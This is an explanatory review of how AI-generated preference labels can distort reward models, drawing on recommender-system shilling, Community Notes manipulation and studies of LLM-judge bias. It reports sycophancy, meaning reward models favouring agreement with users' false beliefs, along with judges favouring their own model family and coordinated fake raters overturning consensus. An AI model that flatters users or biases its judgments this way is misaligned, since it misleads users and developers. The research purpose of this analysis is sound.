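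*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) derives a bound on the difference between a reward model's error on its training labels and its error in the wider population. With a fixed number of raters, more labels per rater lower the bound, but it approaches zero only as the number of raters grows. For a fixed number of labels, the bound is lowest when every label comes from a different person. The paper considers human raters, but if a hundred workers all copy one chatbot, the dataset lists a hundred raters and may contain little more than one rater's opinions. Hiring more workers who do the same would not help, because the chatbot is not a member of the population whose preferences the developer wants to learn.

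### How optimisation enlarges a small gap

A gap of 0.20 looks harmless, since it corresponds to a preference of 55 to 45. Its effect on a language model depends on how hard the developer optimises. The usual penalty for straying from the starting model is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. In the ideal case, the trained model gives response y the probability

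π*(y) ∝ π_base(y) · e^(β r(y)),

where π_base is the starting model and β is the strength of optimisation. A weak penalty corresponds to a large β. For two responses, training multiplies the odds of A against B by e^(βd), so β acts as an exponent on whatever preference the labels contained.

The table applies this to the example in which 55% of people prefer A. The starting model writes A and B equally often, and each cell shows how often the trained model writes A. The β values are illustrative.

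| β | Human labels only | 20% random clicks | 5% fixed-profile labels | 20% fixed-profile labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 54% | 52.5% | 45% |
| 5 | 73% | 69% | 62% | 27% |
| 10 | 88% | 83% | 73% | 12% |
| 20 | 98% | 96% | 88% | 2% |

At β = 10, replacing a fifth of the human labels with the fixed-profile rater's labels changes the output from 88% A to 12% A, although the share of labels favouring A falls by only ten percentage points. Optimisation also exaggerates the preference in purely human labels, since 55% of people prefer A but the model trained on their labels writes it 88% of the time. Some of the exaggeration therefore occurs without AI raters, but they can reverse its direction.

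Developers can also apply a reward model without further training, by generating N responses and keeping the one with the highest score. This method, called best-of-N, depends only on the order of the scores. If the starting model writes A and B equally often and N is 4, best-of-N selects A 94% of the time when A scores higher and 6% of the time when B does. Random clicks that leave the order intact therefore do no harm here, while an AI share just above the 10% threshold does as much damage as a much larger one.

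### Two analyses of human bias

Two analyses from 2026 describe similar ways that biased labels lead to a biased language model. Both study human raters, so applying them to AI raters is an inference, though the mathematics does not depend on who produced a label.

Shapira and colleagues study sycophancy, which they define as agreement with a false belief the user has expressed. They divide the responses the starting model would write into those that agree with the user and those that correct the mistake. Under weak optimisation, training makes agreement more common on a prompt if the agreeing responses have a higher average score than the corrections. This mean-gap condition applies equally to other traits, such as length or flattery.

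If the Bradley–Terry model fits the pooled preferences, the mean gap equals the average log-odds across mixed pairs, which contain one agreeing response and one correction. The reward model can therefore discourage agreement even when raters prefer it in most mixed pairs, because a few pairs in which they very strongly prefer the correction can outweigh many in which they slightly prefer agreement.

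An invented case shows how AI labels can undo this. Assume that the data contains only mixed pairs, each with one agreeing response and one correction, and that all corrections are equally good. Nine in ten agreeing responses are mild and beat a correction 60% of the time. The rest are bad and win only 1% of the time. Agreeing responses win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average score is 0.09 lower than that of the corrections. If a tenth of the labels instead come from an AI rater that chooses the agreeing response 95% of the time, the mild responses win 63.5% of the time and the bad ones 10.4%. The average score of agreeing responses is then 0.28 higher than that of the corrections. Weak optimisation now makes the model agree more often, although human opinion has not changed.

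Most of the change in the learned reward comes from the bad responses. When human raters almost all reject a response, the reward model learns a very large score gap between it and the alternative, and a few contrary labels shrink that gap sharply. Random clicks shrink it too, so the size of the gap is sensitive to contamination even though the ranking of the two responses is hard to flip.

Shapira and colleagues also measured how often reward models favour agreement. For each prompt containing a mistaken belief, they generated 64 responses under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to correct the mistake. They scored these with public reward models trained on human comparisons. In roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. As N grew, best-of-N selection made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others,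 as the theory predicts. The two instructions may also have produced differences in tone, so part of the score gap could reflect style.

They see their analysis as support for feedback from explicit rules or models, which could avoid the biases of human annotators. The mixture formula is compatible with that view, since AI labels improve the reward model if q is closer than p to what the developer wants. But a developer can check whether q is closer only if the labels are declared.

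Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest a different source of bias, in which people who annotate under sustained stress may come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and validation. If a fraction f of annotations comes from stressed raters, and stress changes their probability of choosing a response by δ, the pooled probability becomes p + fδ. This is the mixture formula with f in place of ε and δ in place of q − p.

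In one of their hypothetical examples, f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, which moves a preference from 50% to 53% and adds 0.12 to the score gap. With β = 10, that would multiply the odds of the favoured response by 3.3, so a model that had written it half the time would write it 77% of the time. They present this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and have not measured the effect in preference data.

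The analogy between stressed people and chatbots is incomplete. The proposed effect of stress would grow with exposure to distressing material and appear mainly on emotional prompts. A chatbot's preference for a certain style can instead affect labels on every kind of prompt, and it lasts until the provider changes the model or the rater changes how they ask. Developers who look for drift during a rater's shift, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk recommend, could therefore miss a rater who copied from a chatbot starting with the first task.

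### Where the calculation fails

The examples so far use a single AI share, but raters probably copy more on some tasks than on others. A dataset with an overall AI share of 10% could have a share of 2.5% on the easier four-fifths of the pairs and 40% on the hardest fifth. With p = 0.55 and q = 0.05 throughout, a uniform 10% share would be exactly at the threshold and produce equal scores. With the uneven split, the easy pairs keep a gap of +0.15, while the hard pairs have a gap of −0.62. A developer who knew only the overall share would miss the reversal on the hard pairs, where human judgment was most valuable.

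One response is to let the reliability assigned to labels vary by comparison. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives each comparison a weight w between 0 and 1, the probability that its label matches the true preference. A label with a weight of 0.5 is uninformative, and one with a lower weight is probably wrong. The weights have to be estimated, and correcting them with trusted human labels is a separate problem.

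The formula also predicts little harm when AI raters agree with people. If q = p, the AI share has no effect on the gap. If both favour A but the AI raters do so more strongly, the ranking stays correct but the gap becomes too large. With p = 0.55, q = 0.95 and an AI share of 20%, the gap rises from 0.20 to 0.53, so a narrow human preference looks fairly clear. The damage from AI labels in practice therefore depends on how far q differs from p on real pairs, which researchers have measured by comparing AI and human judgments directly.

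The largest simplification is that the calculation fits each pair separately. In practice, a pair may receive only one label, and a reward model must estimate preferences from patterns across many prompts. Halpern and colleagues write that it must generalise to new responses, to new prompts, and from the sampled annotators to a wider population. If a chatbot prefers long answers, its labels on cooking questions can therefore raise the scores of long answers about law, even if every label on the legal questions is human. Generalisation can also weaken the bias, since honest labels on other prompts may train the model to ignore length.

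Small regularities in the labels can become larger ones in a reward model's scores. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a widely used training collection. When only one of two responses contained jargon, annotators had chosen it 54.4% of the time. For list formatting, the figure was 65.5%. The study then compared people's choices with those of reward models trained on the collection, using pairs of responses created to differ mainly in one such feature. Averaged over five features, the correlation between having more of the feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. The models had learned to reward features that people, if anything, slightly disliked. The study cannot show that the skew in the training data caused this, because the models may have acquired some of their preferences earlier.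 *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites similar findings for length, including evidence that RLHF strongly amplifies a slight preference for longer responses in the data.

A reward model that cannot fit all of its labels may even get the sign of a gap wrong. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four responses in which the average log-odds favour one group by 0.32, but the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores favour the other by 0.07. They also prove that a positive tilt in the labels guarantees a positive mean gap if the tilt is larger than the average fitting error divided by δ(1 − δ), where δ here is a number such that all the probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. With probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and an average error of two percentage points, the tilt would have to exceed 0.22. The gap of 0.20 in the main example is just too small for that guarantee, so for preferences this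 close, fitting errors could reverse the ranking even without AI raters.

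## What recommender-system research found about automated raters

Recommender systems predict what a person will like from existing ratings, and their users have included automated raters since the 1990s. Researchers first added these raters deliberately to fill gaps in the data. Others later studied sellers and partisans who add them secretly. An automated rater with a fixed profile can be useful because the system can learn which users share its tastes and ignore it for everyone else. This protection fails when a fake profile imitates real users, and it is absent from systems that give each item one score for everybody, as most reward models do.

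### Automated raters that helped

Collaborative filtering predicts a person's ratings from the ratings of people with similar tastes. GroupLens, a research project at the University of Minnesota, built an early system of this kind for netnews, a large collection of online discussion groups. The system relied on the assumption that "people who agreed in the past will probably agree again" (*GroupLens*, 1994).

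In collaborative filtering, the server can't determine whether two readers agree unless they have rated some of the same articles. It also has no basis for recommending an article that nobody has rated. In *Using Filtering Agents to Improve Prediction Quality in GroupLens Research Collaborative Filtering System*, Sarwar, Konstan and colleagues (1998) explained that gaps in the ratings reduce both the number of documents a system can recommend and the quality of its recommendations. They filled some of these gaps with filterbots, programs that rate articles by a fixed rule.

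One of their bots scored articles on spelling. In an invented example with two readers and four articles, the bot has rated every article, and neither reader has seen the fourth. The bot's scores could help one reader without troubling the other.

| Rater | Article 1 | Article 2 | Article 3 | Article 4 | Correlation with the bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling bot | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | – |
| Ana | 5 | 2 | 4 | ? | 0.996 |
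| Ben | 2 | 3 | 5 | ? | −0.05 |

Ana's ratings rise and fall with the bot's, perhaps because careless spelling annoys her or because careless writers also argue badly. The system therefore treats the bot as a reader with similar tastes. A common formula predicts Ana's rating of article 4 by taking her average (3.67) and adding the bot's rating of that article minus the bot's own average (5 − 3.75), which gives about 4.9. Ben's ratings are almost unrelated to spelling, so the bot would have very little influence on his predictions once the system found a rater whose ratings matched his better.

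Sarwar and colleagues found in experiments that even a filterbot as simple as the spelling checker could make a system with few ratings more useful. *Combining Collaborative Filtering with Personal Agents for Better Recommendations* (Good, Schafer and colleagues, 1999) later combined filtering agents with other users' opinions. It concluded that people don't have to choose among agents, since they can use all of them and "let the CF [collaborative filtering] framework select the best ones".

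The spelling bot was a poor judge of journalism and repeated its mistakes on every article. These mistakes did little harm because the system measured how well the bot predicted each reader's ratings. The operators also knew which ratings came from bots and could remove any bot that didn't help.

### How a fake profile becomes a neighbour

A dishonest rater can exploit the same matching process. A nearest-neighbour algorithm, the standard method in early commercial recommenders, finds users whose past ratings resemble a given person's, then averages their ratings of an item to predict that person's rating. Ratings are its only evidence about who these neighbours are, so a profile that agrees with real users on ordinary items will become their neighbour, and its rating of the item it was built to promote will enter their predictions.

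Researchers use the term shilling for adding fake profiles to raise or lower chosen items. Yan and Van Roy (2018), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, review the early experiments, most of which added fake profiles to public rating data and compared the predictions before and after. Nearest-neighbour algorithms and their variants were easy to manipulate. The most effective fake profiles were hard to distinguish from honest ones except in their ratings of the promoted products. Two other methods, which summarise all the ratings through a few underlying patterns instead of looking up individual neighbours, were harder to manipulate.

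Fake profiles can keep distorting predictions however much the system learns about a user. Yan and Van Roy constructed a case in which all honest users agree about every product, but each has rated only some of them. Half of the profiles in the data are fake, and each one matches an honest profile on the products that the honest user rated and is wrong about the rest. However many ratings a new user gives, fake profiles match them as well as honest ones do, so they remain among the user's neighbours. For every second product, two-thirds of the neighbours' ratings are right and one-third are wrong, so the algorithm predicts 2/3 where it should predict 1. The root-mean-square error stays at 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1.

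This is an extreme case, but it shows that in a nearest-neighbour system, a fake profile that has just contributed to a wrong prediction can still be among the closest matches for the next one.

### A limit on the damage

Yan and Van Roy also proved that some algorithms do learn from such mistakes. They call an algorithm linear if what it learns from two groups of profiles together is the average of what it would learn from each alone, weighted by the number of profiles in each group. Suppose a fraction r of the profiles is fake. Before a new user rates anything, the honest data has weight 1 − r and the fake data has weight r. The algorithm then uses each of the user's ratings as evidence of which group describes them better, and shifts the weights accordingly.

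For example, let r be 10%, and suppose that the honest data gives each of the user's actual ratings a probability of 0.8 while the fake data gives it 0.5. After five ratings, the weight of the fake data has dropped from 10% to about 1%:

0.1 × 0.5⁵ / (0.1 × 0.5⁵ + 0.9 × 0.8⁵) ≈ 0.01.

The general result limits the distortion, defined as the average KL divergence between the predictions with and without the fake profiles, over a user's first n ratings:

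distortion ≤ (1/n) · ln(1 / (1 − r)).

Any sequence of n ratings is at least (1 − r) times as probable under the combined data as under the honest data alone. The logarithm of the ratio of the honest probability to the combined probability is therefore at most ln(1/(1 − r)), however long the sequence is. This limits the total distortion over all n predictions, so the average distortion falls as n grows.

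Measured on the ratings' 0-to-1 scale, the root-mean-square distortion is at most √(ln(1/(1 − r)) / 2n). The table, calculated from this formula, gives the number of ratings a user must supply to keep the limit below 0.05. For yes-or-no ratings, a limit of 0.05 means that a system that would otherwise be right 80% of the time is still right at least 75% of the time.

| Share of fake profiles | Ratings needed from the user |
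|---|---|
| 1% | 3 |
| 10% | 22 |
| 20% | 45 |
| 50% | 139 |

The limit holds even if the manipulators coordinate and know all the honest ratings. But it applies to the average over the products a user rates, so distortion may still be severe for a single promoted product. It also assumes that the user's tastes follow the patterns in the honest data. When a user has unusual tastes, their ratings give the algorithm less evidence against the fake profiles.

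To test the theory, Yan and Van Roy sampled 5,000 Netflix users who had given 200,000 ratings to 500 films. They treated 4,000 of the users as honest training data and predicted the ratings of the other 1,000. They then added enough fake profiles to make up 10%, 30% or 50% of the training data, each promoting half of the films and giving the rest ordinary-looking ratings. The two algorithms covered by the theory stayed below the limit at all three percentages, while the nearest-neighbour algorithm went far above it.

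For users with long histories, the two robust algorithms also had lower prediction error than the nearest-neighbour algorithm. None of the three was as accurate as Netflix's own system, which the researchers had not tried to match.

### Random raters and spammers on MovieLens

De Kerchove and Van Dooren (2007), in *Iterative Filtering for a Dynamical Reputation System*, gave each film a single score for everyone, which is closer to what a reward model does than the predictions for individuals that Yan and Van Roy studied. They used 100,000 ratings of 1,682 films by 943 users of MovieLens, GroupLens's film recommender. They added 237 artificial raters, a fifth of the new total, and summed how far each film's score moved.

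The test used raters who gave random scores in one run and spammers who gave the lowest score to every film except one favourite in the other. It also compared a plain average with a weighted average that counts some raters' scores more than others.

| Added raters | Total shift, plain average | Total shift, weighted average | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 237 random raters | 259 | 182 | 30% |
| 237 spammers | 638 | 267 | 58% |

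With plain averages, the spammers moved the scores about 2.5 times as far as the same number of random raters did. This fits the earlier calculation for reward models, in which labels that all err in one direction did more harm than random clicks. But part of the gap may come from a difference in the number of ratings, because the random raters scored only some films and the paper does not say how many ratings each group gave.

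The weighted method starts by giving every rater equal weight and calculates a score for each film. It then measures how far each rater's ratings are from these scores, reduces the weight of raters who are far away, and recalculates the scores. It repeats this until the scores settle. Suppose four people rate a set of films 0.75 and one spammer rates them all 0. The plain average is 0.60. With one reasonable setting of the method, the score rises to 0.68 after the first correction, then to 0.71, and settles at about 0.73, close to the 0.75 that the four people gave.

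With two honest people and three spammers, the same procedure favours the spammers instead. The plain average is 0.30, and the weighted score falls to about 0.19, because the honest people are now far from the consensus. The method amplifies whatever most raters agree on. It works on MovieLens because four-fifths of the raters are real people and the spammers are easy to recognise.

De Kerchove and Van Dooren call the behaviour of their artificial raters "somewhat naive". They note that a cleverer cheater could first earn trust by rating honestly, but they expect coordinated ratings of the same few items to expose such cheaters. This kind of weighting could also penalise honest people with unusual tastes, because the method measures only their disagreement with the majority.

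### Community Notes and the 12% threshold

Community Notes is a system on the social network X in which volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts and other volunteers rate whether the notes are helpful. X publishes only the notes that people with different political views find helpful. To identify them, the algorithm breaks each rating down into parts:

rating ≈ overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's leaning × note's leaning).

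If a note gets good ratings only from raters who share its leaning, the last term accounts for those ratings and the estimated helpfulness stays low. A note qualifies for publication if its estimated helpfulness is above 0.4 and its leaning is not too strong. A helpfulness filter also excludes raters if fewer than two-thirds of their ratings match the algorithm's results.

Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's open-source code on simulated ratings so that they knew which notes were helpful. A typical dataset had 10,750 raters, 20,000 notes and about 1.8 million ratings, distributed among notes and raters as on the real site. Even with no bad raters, and with every rater behaving exactly as the algorithm assumes, the algorithm failed to publish roughly 40% of the helpful notes. In a smaller test where all 2,000 raters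 judged all 2,000 notes, it failed to publish only about 1%, so much of the failure to publish helpful notes probably comes from having too few ratings per note.

The researchers then added two kinds of bad raters. Indiscriminate bad raters judged unhelpful notes honestly but reversed their ratings of helpful ones. When they made up about 12% of all raters, the system published only unhelpful notes. When they reversed their ratings only about 70% of the time, they had to make up more than 20% of all raters to produce the same result.

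Coordinated bad raters reversed their ratings only for helpful notes with a particular leaning. They had to make up about 20% of all raters to suppress all the helpful notes on the targeted side, and they hardly affected notes on the other side. The share of targeted notes that the algorithm published fell from about 20% to 1%. When honest raters were polarised, or mostly rated notes from one side, as few as 5% of raters could suppress 90% of the targeted notes.

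The helpfulness filter removed almost all of the indiscriminate bad raters until they reached about 12% of the total. Beyond that point, they had shifted the consensus enough that their ratings matched the algorithm's output again, so the filter let them through. When the bad raters were coordinated, most of the raters the filter removed were honest, even at levels where it still caught many of the bad ones.

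Truong and colleagues attribute the collapse to the filter's failure. Their supplementary tests cast some doubt on this, because turning the filter off made little difference to the error rates. The filter's failure is therefore more likely a symptom of the shifted consensus than the main cause of the collapse. The filter also offered little protection even when it was catching most of the bad raters.

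The 12% figure does not establish a safe limit for AI labels. The simulated bad raters opposed the honest verdict on exactly the notes that mattered, whereas a chatbot agrees with people on many items and disagrees for other reasons. The figure also depends on X's publication rule and on the assumption that one number captures a person's political leaning. The simulation does show that a system can fail suddenly. It can appear to work well with 8% bad raters and be useless with 13%, so good results at a low share are weak evidence that a somewhat higher share is safe.

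### Giving careful raters more influence

One response to bad raters is to make each rater's influence depend on their record. In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) changed one term of the algorithm, multiplying a note's helpfulness by a separate number, ρ, for each rater. ρ is high for raters whose scores closely follow the quality of notes, after allowing for leniency and political leaning, and low for those who vote by party or at random.

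Suppose eight raters with ρ = 1 give a note an adjusted rating of 0.6 and two raters with ρ = 0.5 give it −0.4. The original algorithm weights all ten equally and gives 0.40, right at the threshold for publication. The new method multiplies each rating by ρ and divides the total by the sum of the squared ρ values, which gives (8 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.5 × 0.4) / (8 + 2 × 0.25), or about 0.52.

Goyal and colleagues explain why a more obvious fix fails. Statisticians often give more weight to observations with less unexplained variation, which here would mean giving more weight to the most predictable raters. On Community Notes data, this favored fixed profiles, such as strict partisans and people who mark every note as helpful. A developer who selected preference raters for their consistency could make the same mistake, since a person who always copies one chatbot may well look like the most consistent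 worker on the project.

The researchers tested their method on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. A rater's ρ appears to be a stable trait. When they randomly split each rater's history into two halves and estimated a simple version of ρ from each, the two estimates correlated at 0.41 overall and 0.89 among people with at least 500 ratings. On notes with many ratings, the new method needed 26–40% fewer ratings to reach the same accuracy as the original. This comparison treated each model's own later estimates as correct, so it measures how quickly a model's estimates settle and would not detect a model that settles on the wrong answer.

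They then simulated coordinated attacks on real notes, using accounts with an established record. The average squared shift in the attacked notes' scores was 8% to 39% smaller than under the original algorithm, depending on the size of the attack. The largest attack involved 7,756 raters, about 2% of the total. The protection may have been only partial because ρ depends on a rater's whole history, which lets accounts with a good record keep much of their influence while they misuse it.

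In fully simulated data, where the true quality was known, the new method's advantage grew with the share of bad raters. When half of the raters were bad, the method reduced the error in estimated note quality from 0.324 to 0.204. These bad raters ignored quality, as the model assumes, whereas those in Truong and colleagues' study worked against it. Nobody has yet shown that the new method would prevent the collapse that Truong and colleagues found.

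This method would handle an AI rater with reasonable judgment even less well. Such a rater would agree with the consensus on most items and so receive a normal or even high ρ. Its preference for longer answers, for example, would then enter the scores at full weight.

### AI agents as users

The artificial raters in these experiments follow simple rules. Two studies from 2026 instead looked at users that are language models. Both used data from Moltbook, a Reddit-like site where every account belongs to an AI agent and people can only watch.

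In *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?*, Li, Han and Zhang (2026) tried to predict which forums an agent would join next. They used ten weeks of posts and comments from the 79,643 agents with at least five contributions. They trained nine recommendation methods on the first nine weeks and tested them on the tenth. For six of these methods, the table shows the share of an agent's newly joined forums that appeared in the top ten suggestions, averaged over agents.

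| Method | How it chooses forums | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity | The busiest forums, the same list for everyone | 2.3% |
| Item-based neighbours | Forums that share members with the agent's forums | 2.4% |
| Sequence model | Patterns in the order in which agents join forums | 2.3% |
| Personal profile (matrix factorisation) | A learned set of tastes for each agent | 1.5% |
| User-based neighbours | Forums of similar agents | 1.5% |
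| Content match | Forums that resemble the agent's own posts | 0.6% |

No method identified many of the forums that agents used, but methods that modelled individual agents did worse than a list of the busiest forums. A shortage of data doesn't fully explain this. Among agents with at least 100 contributions, the personal-profile method found 0.2% of the forums, compared with 0.8% for item-based neighbours. The agents' written descriptions of themselves, such as "crypto-native entity", barely helped predict which forums they used. The predictions also didn't get worse when several weeks separated the training data from the test data. Predictions about people usually do, because people's interests change.

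AI raters may still have fixed profiles despite this result, because personalisation helps only when users differ from one another. If thousands of agents run on a few similar language models, as Li and colleagues suggest in one of their explanations, they may share much the same tastes, and a list of popular forums will capture those tastes as well as a personalised list would. The lack of change over time is also consistent with this explanation.

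The study can't settle the question because it excluded forums that an agent had already joined. If an agent had a strong, steady interest in one forum and returned every week, the test would not count those visits. Li and colleagues also had no human comparison on the same task and relied on published results from sites such as Amazon and Yelp, where the data is denser. And joining a forum is different from judging which of two answers is better.

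In *Behind the Prompt*, Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when less reliable agents enter the training data. They collected 370,737 posts by 46,872 agents from Moltbook's first 12 days. They ranked the agents by five account signals, including a verified email address, a link to a known owner and a reputation score, and compared the top 40% (the "high-validation" group) with the bottom 40% (the "low-validation" group).

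The researchers trained a click model, which estimates how likely a post is to attract an upvote, and gradually replaced high-validation agents in the training data with low-validation ones. They measured the model's accuracy by AUC, here the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen upvoted post above a randomly chosen post without an upvote. When low-validation agents made up half of the training data, AUC fell from 0.640 to 0.586, which the researchers report as a drop of 8.5%. Random guessing would score 0.5, so the model's advantage over guessing shrank from 0.140 to 0.086, or by almost 40%.

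The result shows that a model loses accuracy when users who behave differently replace some of those it learned from. The same could happen if agents joined a site for people, but both groups here consist of AI agents, so the result doesn't measure what AI raters do to human data. Zerhoudi and colleagues say it remains open whether their findings extend to sites with both human and AI users. The low-validation agents also upvoted less often, 44% of the time against 76% for the other group. The researchers argue that this difference alone can't explain the decline, because AUC depends on ranking and not on overall rates.

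### From recommenders to reward models

Recommenders record who gave each rating and make predictions for individuals, while most reward models pool everyone's labels. The most reassuring results above depend on features that pooled reward models lack.

In Yan and Van Roy's theory, a recommender is protected from fake profiles because it can compare them with the ratings of the person receiving the recommendation. In the earlier example, five ratings from one user cut the weight of the fake profiles from 10% to about 1%. A pooled reward model has no individual user's ratings to compare against, so in the mixture formula a 10% share of AI labels keeps its full weight. The safeguard that filterbots had in recommender systems is missing for the same reason, so a reward model trained on the spelling bot's choices would favour well-spelled answers for both Ana and Ben.

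Community Notes and the MovieLens reputation test are better guides because they also give each item a single score. Any check that compares raters with a consensus they helped form should therefore have the same weakness in preference data. If several chatbots share a preference and enough raters consult them, the raters who judge for themselves will look like outliers.

The remedies are harder to apply to preference data. To weight raters by their record, a developer needs many items that several people have judged. Each MovieLens user had rated at least 20 films, and each note in Truong and colleagues' simulations had at least five ratings. A preference pair often has only one label, so the developer can't directly check whether its rater agrees with anyone else. A developer can create overlap by keeping rater identities and giving some of the pairs to several people, but this means collecting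 fewer different pairs. The overlap also lets the developer look for suspicious raters.

Some reward models do adapt to individuals, including the kind Barreto and colleagues studied. In principle, they could limit a chatbot's influence to the raters who copied it, much as a recommender limits the spelling bot's influence to readers like Ana. Nobody in the studies above tried this with preference data. It would also help only if the developer excluded the copiers' profiles when deciding what most people want, which requires knowing which raters copied.

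## How AI judgments differ from human ones

Language models differ from people in a few consistent ways when judging the same answers. They choose longer answers somewhat more often, favour text from related models and tend to make the same mistakes as each other. Their verdicts on single pairs are less stable than these tendencies, because many models change their choice when the two answers swap places. A fixed profile of a model's biases therefore describes its choices over many pairs better than its verdict on any one pair.

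### Agreement on the same pairs

In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had people and twelve language models judge 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. Experienced annotators spent about 12 minutes on each pair, choosing the better response or a tie on five criteria: relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. The newest models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all from 2025.

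Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the annotators most often, on 68.8% of verdicts. Always giving the most common human answer would have matched 66.0% of verdicts, largely because people saw no difference in safety in 94.6% of pairs and no difference in truthfulness in 72.4%. Only one annotator labelled each pair, so the study doesn't measure how often two annotators would disagree.

The models called ties much less often than people did, which can distort preference data. If people are evenly split between two responses, human labels alone give them equal scores. Replacing a tenth of those labels with AI labels that favour one response 95% of the time creates a gap of 0.18 between the scores. Because the human labels are evenly split, even a tiny share of such AI labels produces a preference that people don't have.

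A model's written explanation doesn't reveal that its verdict differs from the human label. When the two differed, the explanation was still a coherent argument for the model's verdict, and readers who saw only the explanation could identify that verdict 87% of the time.

### Length and order

Ten of the twelve models chose the longer response more often than the annotators did. On average, the models chose it in 64.9% of comparisons and the annotators in 60.2%. In judgments of overall quality, the difference disappeared when the responses were of similar length and reached 9.1 points when one was at least twice as long as the other. Longer responses also tend to contain more content, so these figures don't isolate a preference for length itself. Since only two models were exceptions, at least one of the three newest must share the tendency.

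The earlier calculations assumed a much stronger tendency than this average, with the rater choosing the less popular response 95% of the time. If a fifth of the labels came from models with the average tendency, the share of labels favouring longer responses would rise from 60.2% to 61.1%, and the corresponding score gap from 0.41 to 0.45. AI labels can still affect an individual pair far more if a chatbot judges it the same way every time.

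Mikhailov and colleagues tested for order effects by showing the models every pair again with the responses swapped. The position score in the table is +1 for a model that always chooses the first response and −1 for one that always chooses the second.

| Model | Position score | Verdicts unchanged by the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.48 | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.30 | 44% |
| GPT-4o mini | +0.16 | 67% |
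| Qwen3-32B | −0.01 | 68% |
| GPT-5 | −0.07 | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.01 | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.00 | 87% |

The three newest models had little or no preference for a position but still changed 13–17% of their verdicts. Qwen3-32B also had no preferred position but changed almost a third of its verdicts, so its instability looks more like noise.

Older open models did worse in *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026). Judges from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families picked a different winner after 55.4% of swaps in response order. Random choices would change the winner only half the time, so position must have influenced these judges.

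A preference for the first response does less harm than a preference for length. If the platform shows responses in random order, a rater who always picks the first one produces labels unrelated to the responses' content, much like random clicks. A preference for length still affects the labels, because a response's length doesn't change with its position. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), which tested models that handle images as well as text, also found that length swayed them more than order.

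### Text from related models

A judge that often picks its own family's answers may be recognising good answers. To account for this, Awuni and colleagues compared how different judges scored the same answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% of the available points, while the other three judges gave them 54.4%, a difference of 7.6 points. Yi's answers were weaker, but the gap was the same, with 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others. Each judge's own verdicts, taken alone, would have made the Qwen judge seem strongly biased and the Yi judge unbiased.

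All four families had such a lift, ranging from 3.4 to 8.4 points. It didn't shrink when the researchers adjusted for human judgments of quality on a subset of the pairs. Familiarity may explain much of it. On average, the judges gave each token (a word or part of a word) in a relative's answer about twice the probability they gave tokens in other answers. Including these probabilities in the analysis reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, though that doesn't prove familiarity was the cause.

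Newer models also favour responses from their own family. In nine of the twelve pairings that Mikhailov and colleagues examined, a judge favoured its own or a related model's responses by 5.2 to 11.0 points, measured against the choices of annotators and unrelated judges. The largest effect was GPT-5's preference for responses by GPT-4. But family membership doesn't fully predict a judge's preferences, since GPT-4o mini favoured its own responses by 10.0 points and disfavoured GPT-4's by 7.0.

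This could affect a company that pays people to compare its model with a competitor's. If some of them paste both answers into the company's own chatbot, its model may win comparisons it would have lost with human judges.

Models may also prefer AI-written text in general. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), language models chose between human-written texts and versions by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and mostly favoured the AI versions for products and research papers. The study also recorded human choices, which help to check whether the AI versions were simply better. A reanalysis, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), found no detectable extra preference for a model's own text in that data. If models share this preference for AI-written text, raters who consult different chatbots would still favour AI-written answers over human ones. This would not matter for pairs in which AI wrote both answers.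 The size of the effect for current models is uncertain because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations old.

### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model from another company if that model learned from the judge's text. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, demonstrated this in four steps:

1. GPT-4o wrote answers to 30,000 prompts, and Gemini 1.5 wrote its own answers to the same prompts.
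2. The researchers trained one copy of a small model, Mistral-7B, on GPT-4o's answers and another on Gemini's. Each copy, called a student, picked up some of its teacher's style along with the content.
3. Both students answered new questions.
4. GPT-4o and Gemini each judged which student had answered better.

The preference leakage score measures how far each judge favours its own student. Suppose GPT-4o gives its student 60% of the wins and Gemini gives that same student 40%. GPT-4o's figure is then 20% above the average of 50%. If Gemini favours its own student equally, the score is 20%. GPT-4o and Gemini scored 23.6%, averaged over two sets of questions. If the students were evenly matched, each would win about 62% of comparisons under its own judge and 38% under the other.

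The score shrank as the relationship between judge and teacher became more distant. It fell to 8.9% when the judges were other models from the same series, such as GPT-4 Turbo in place of GPT-4o, and to 2.8% when they were older models from the same companies. The score also rose with the share of the teacher's text in the training data, and Li and colleagues found no threshold below which it disappeared.

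The judges could not reliably identify their own students' answers when asked, so they were probably not favouring them deliberately. Style and formatting accounted for part of the effect. In a later run with a newer Gemini judge, rewriting the answers to remove stylistic cues cut the GPT–Gemini score from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was weakest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, and stronger on subjective ones, where human preferences matter most.

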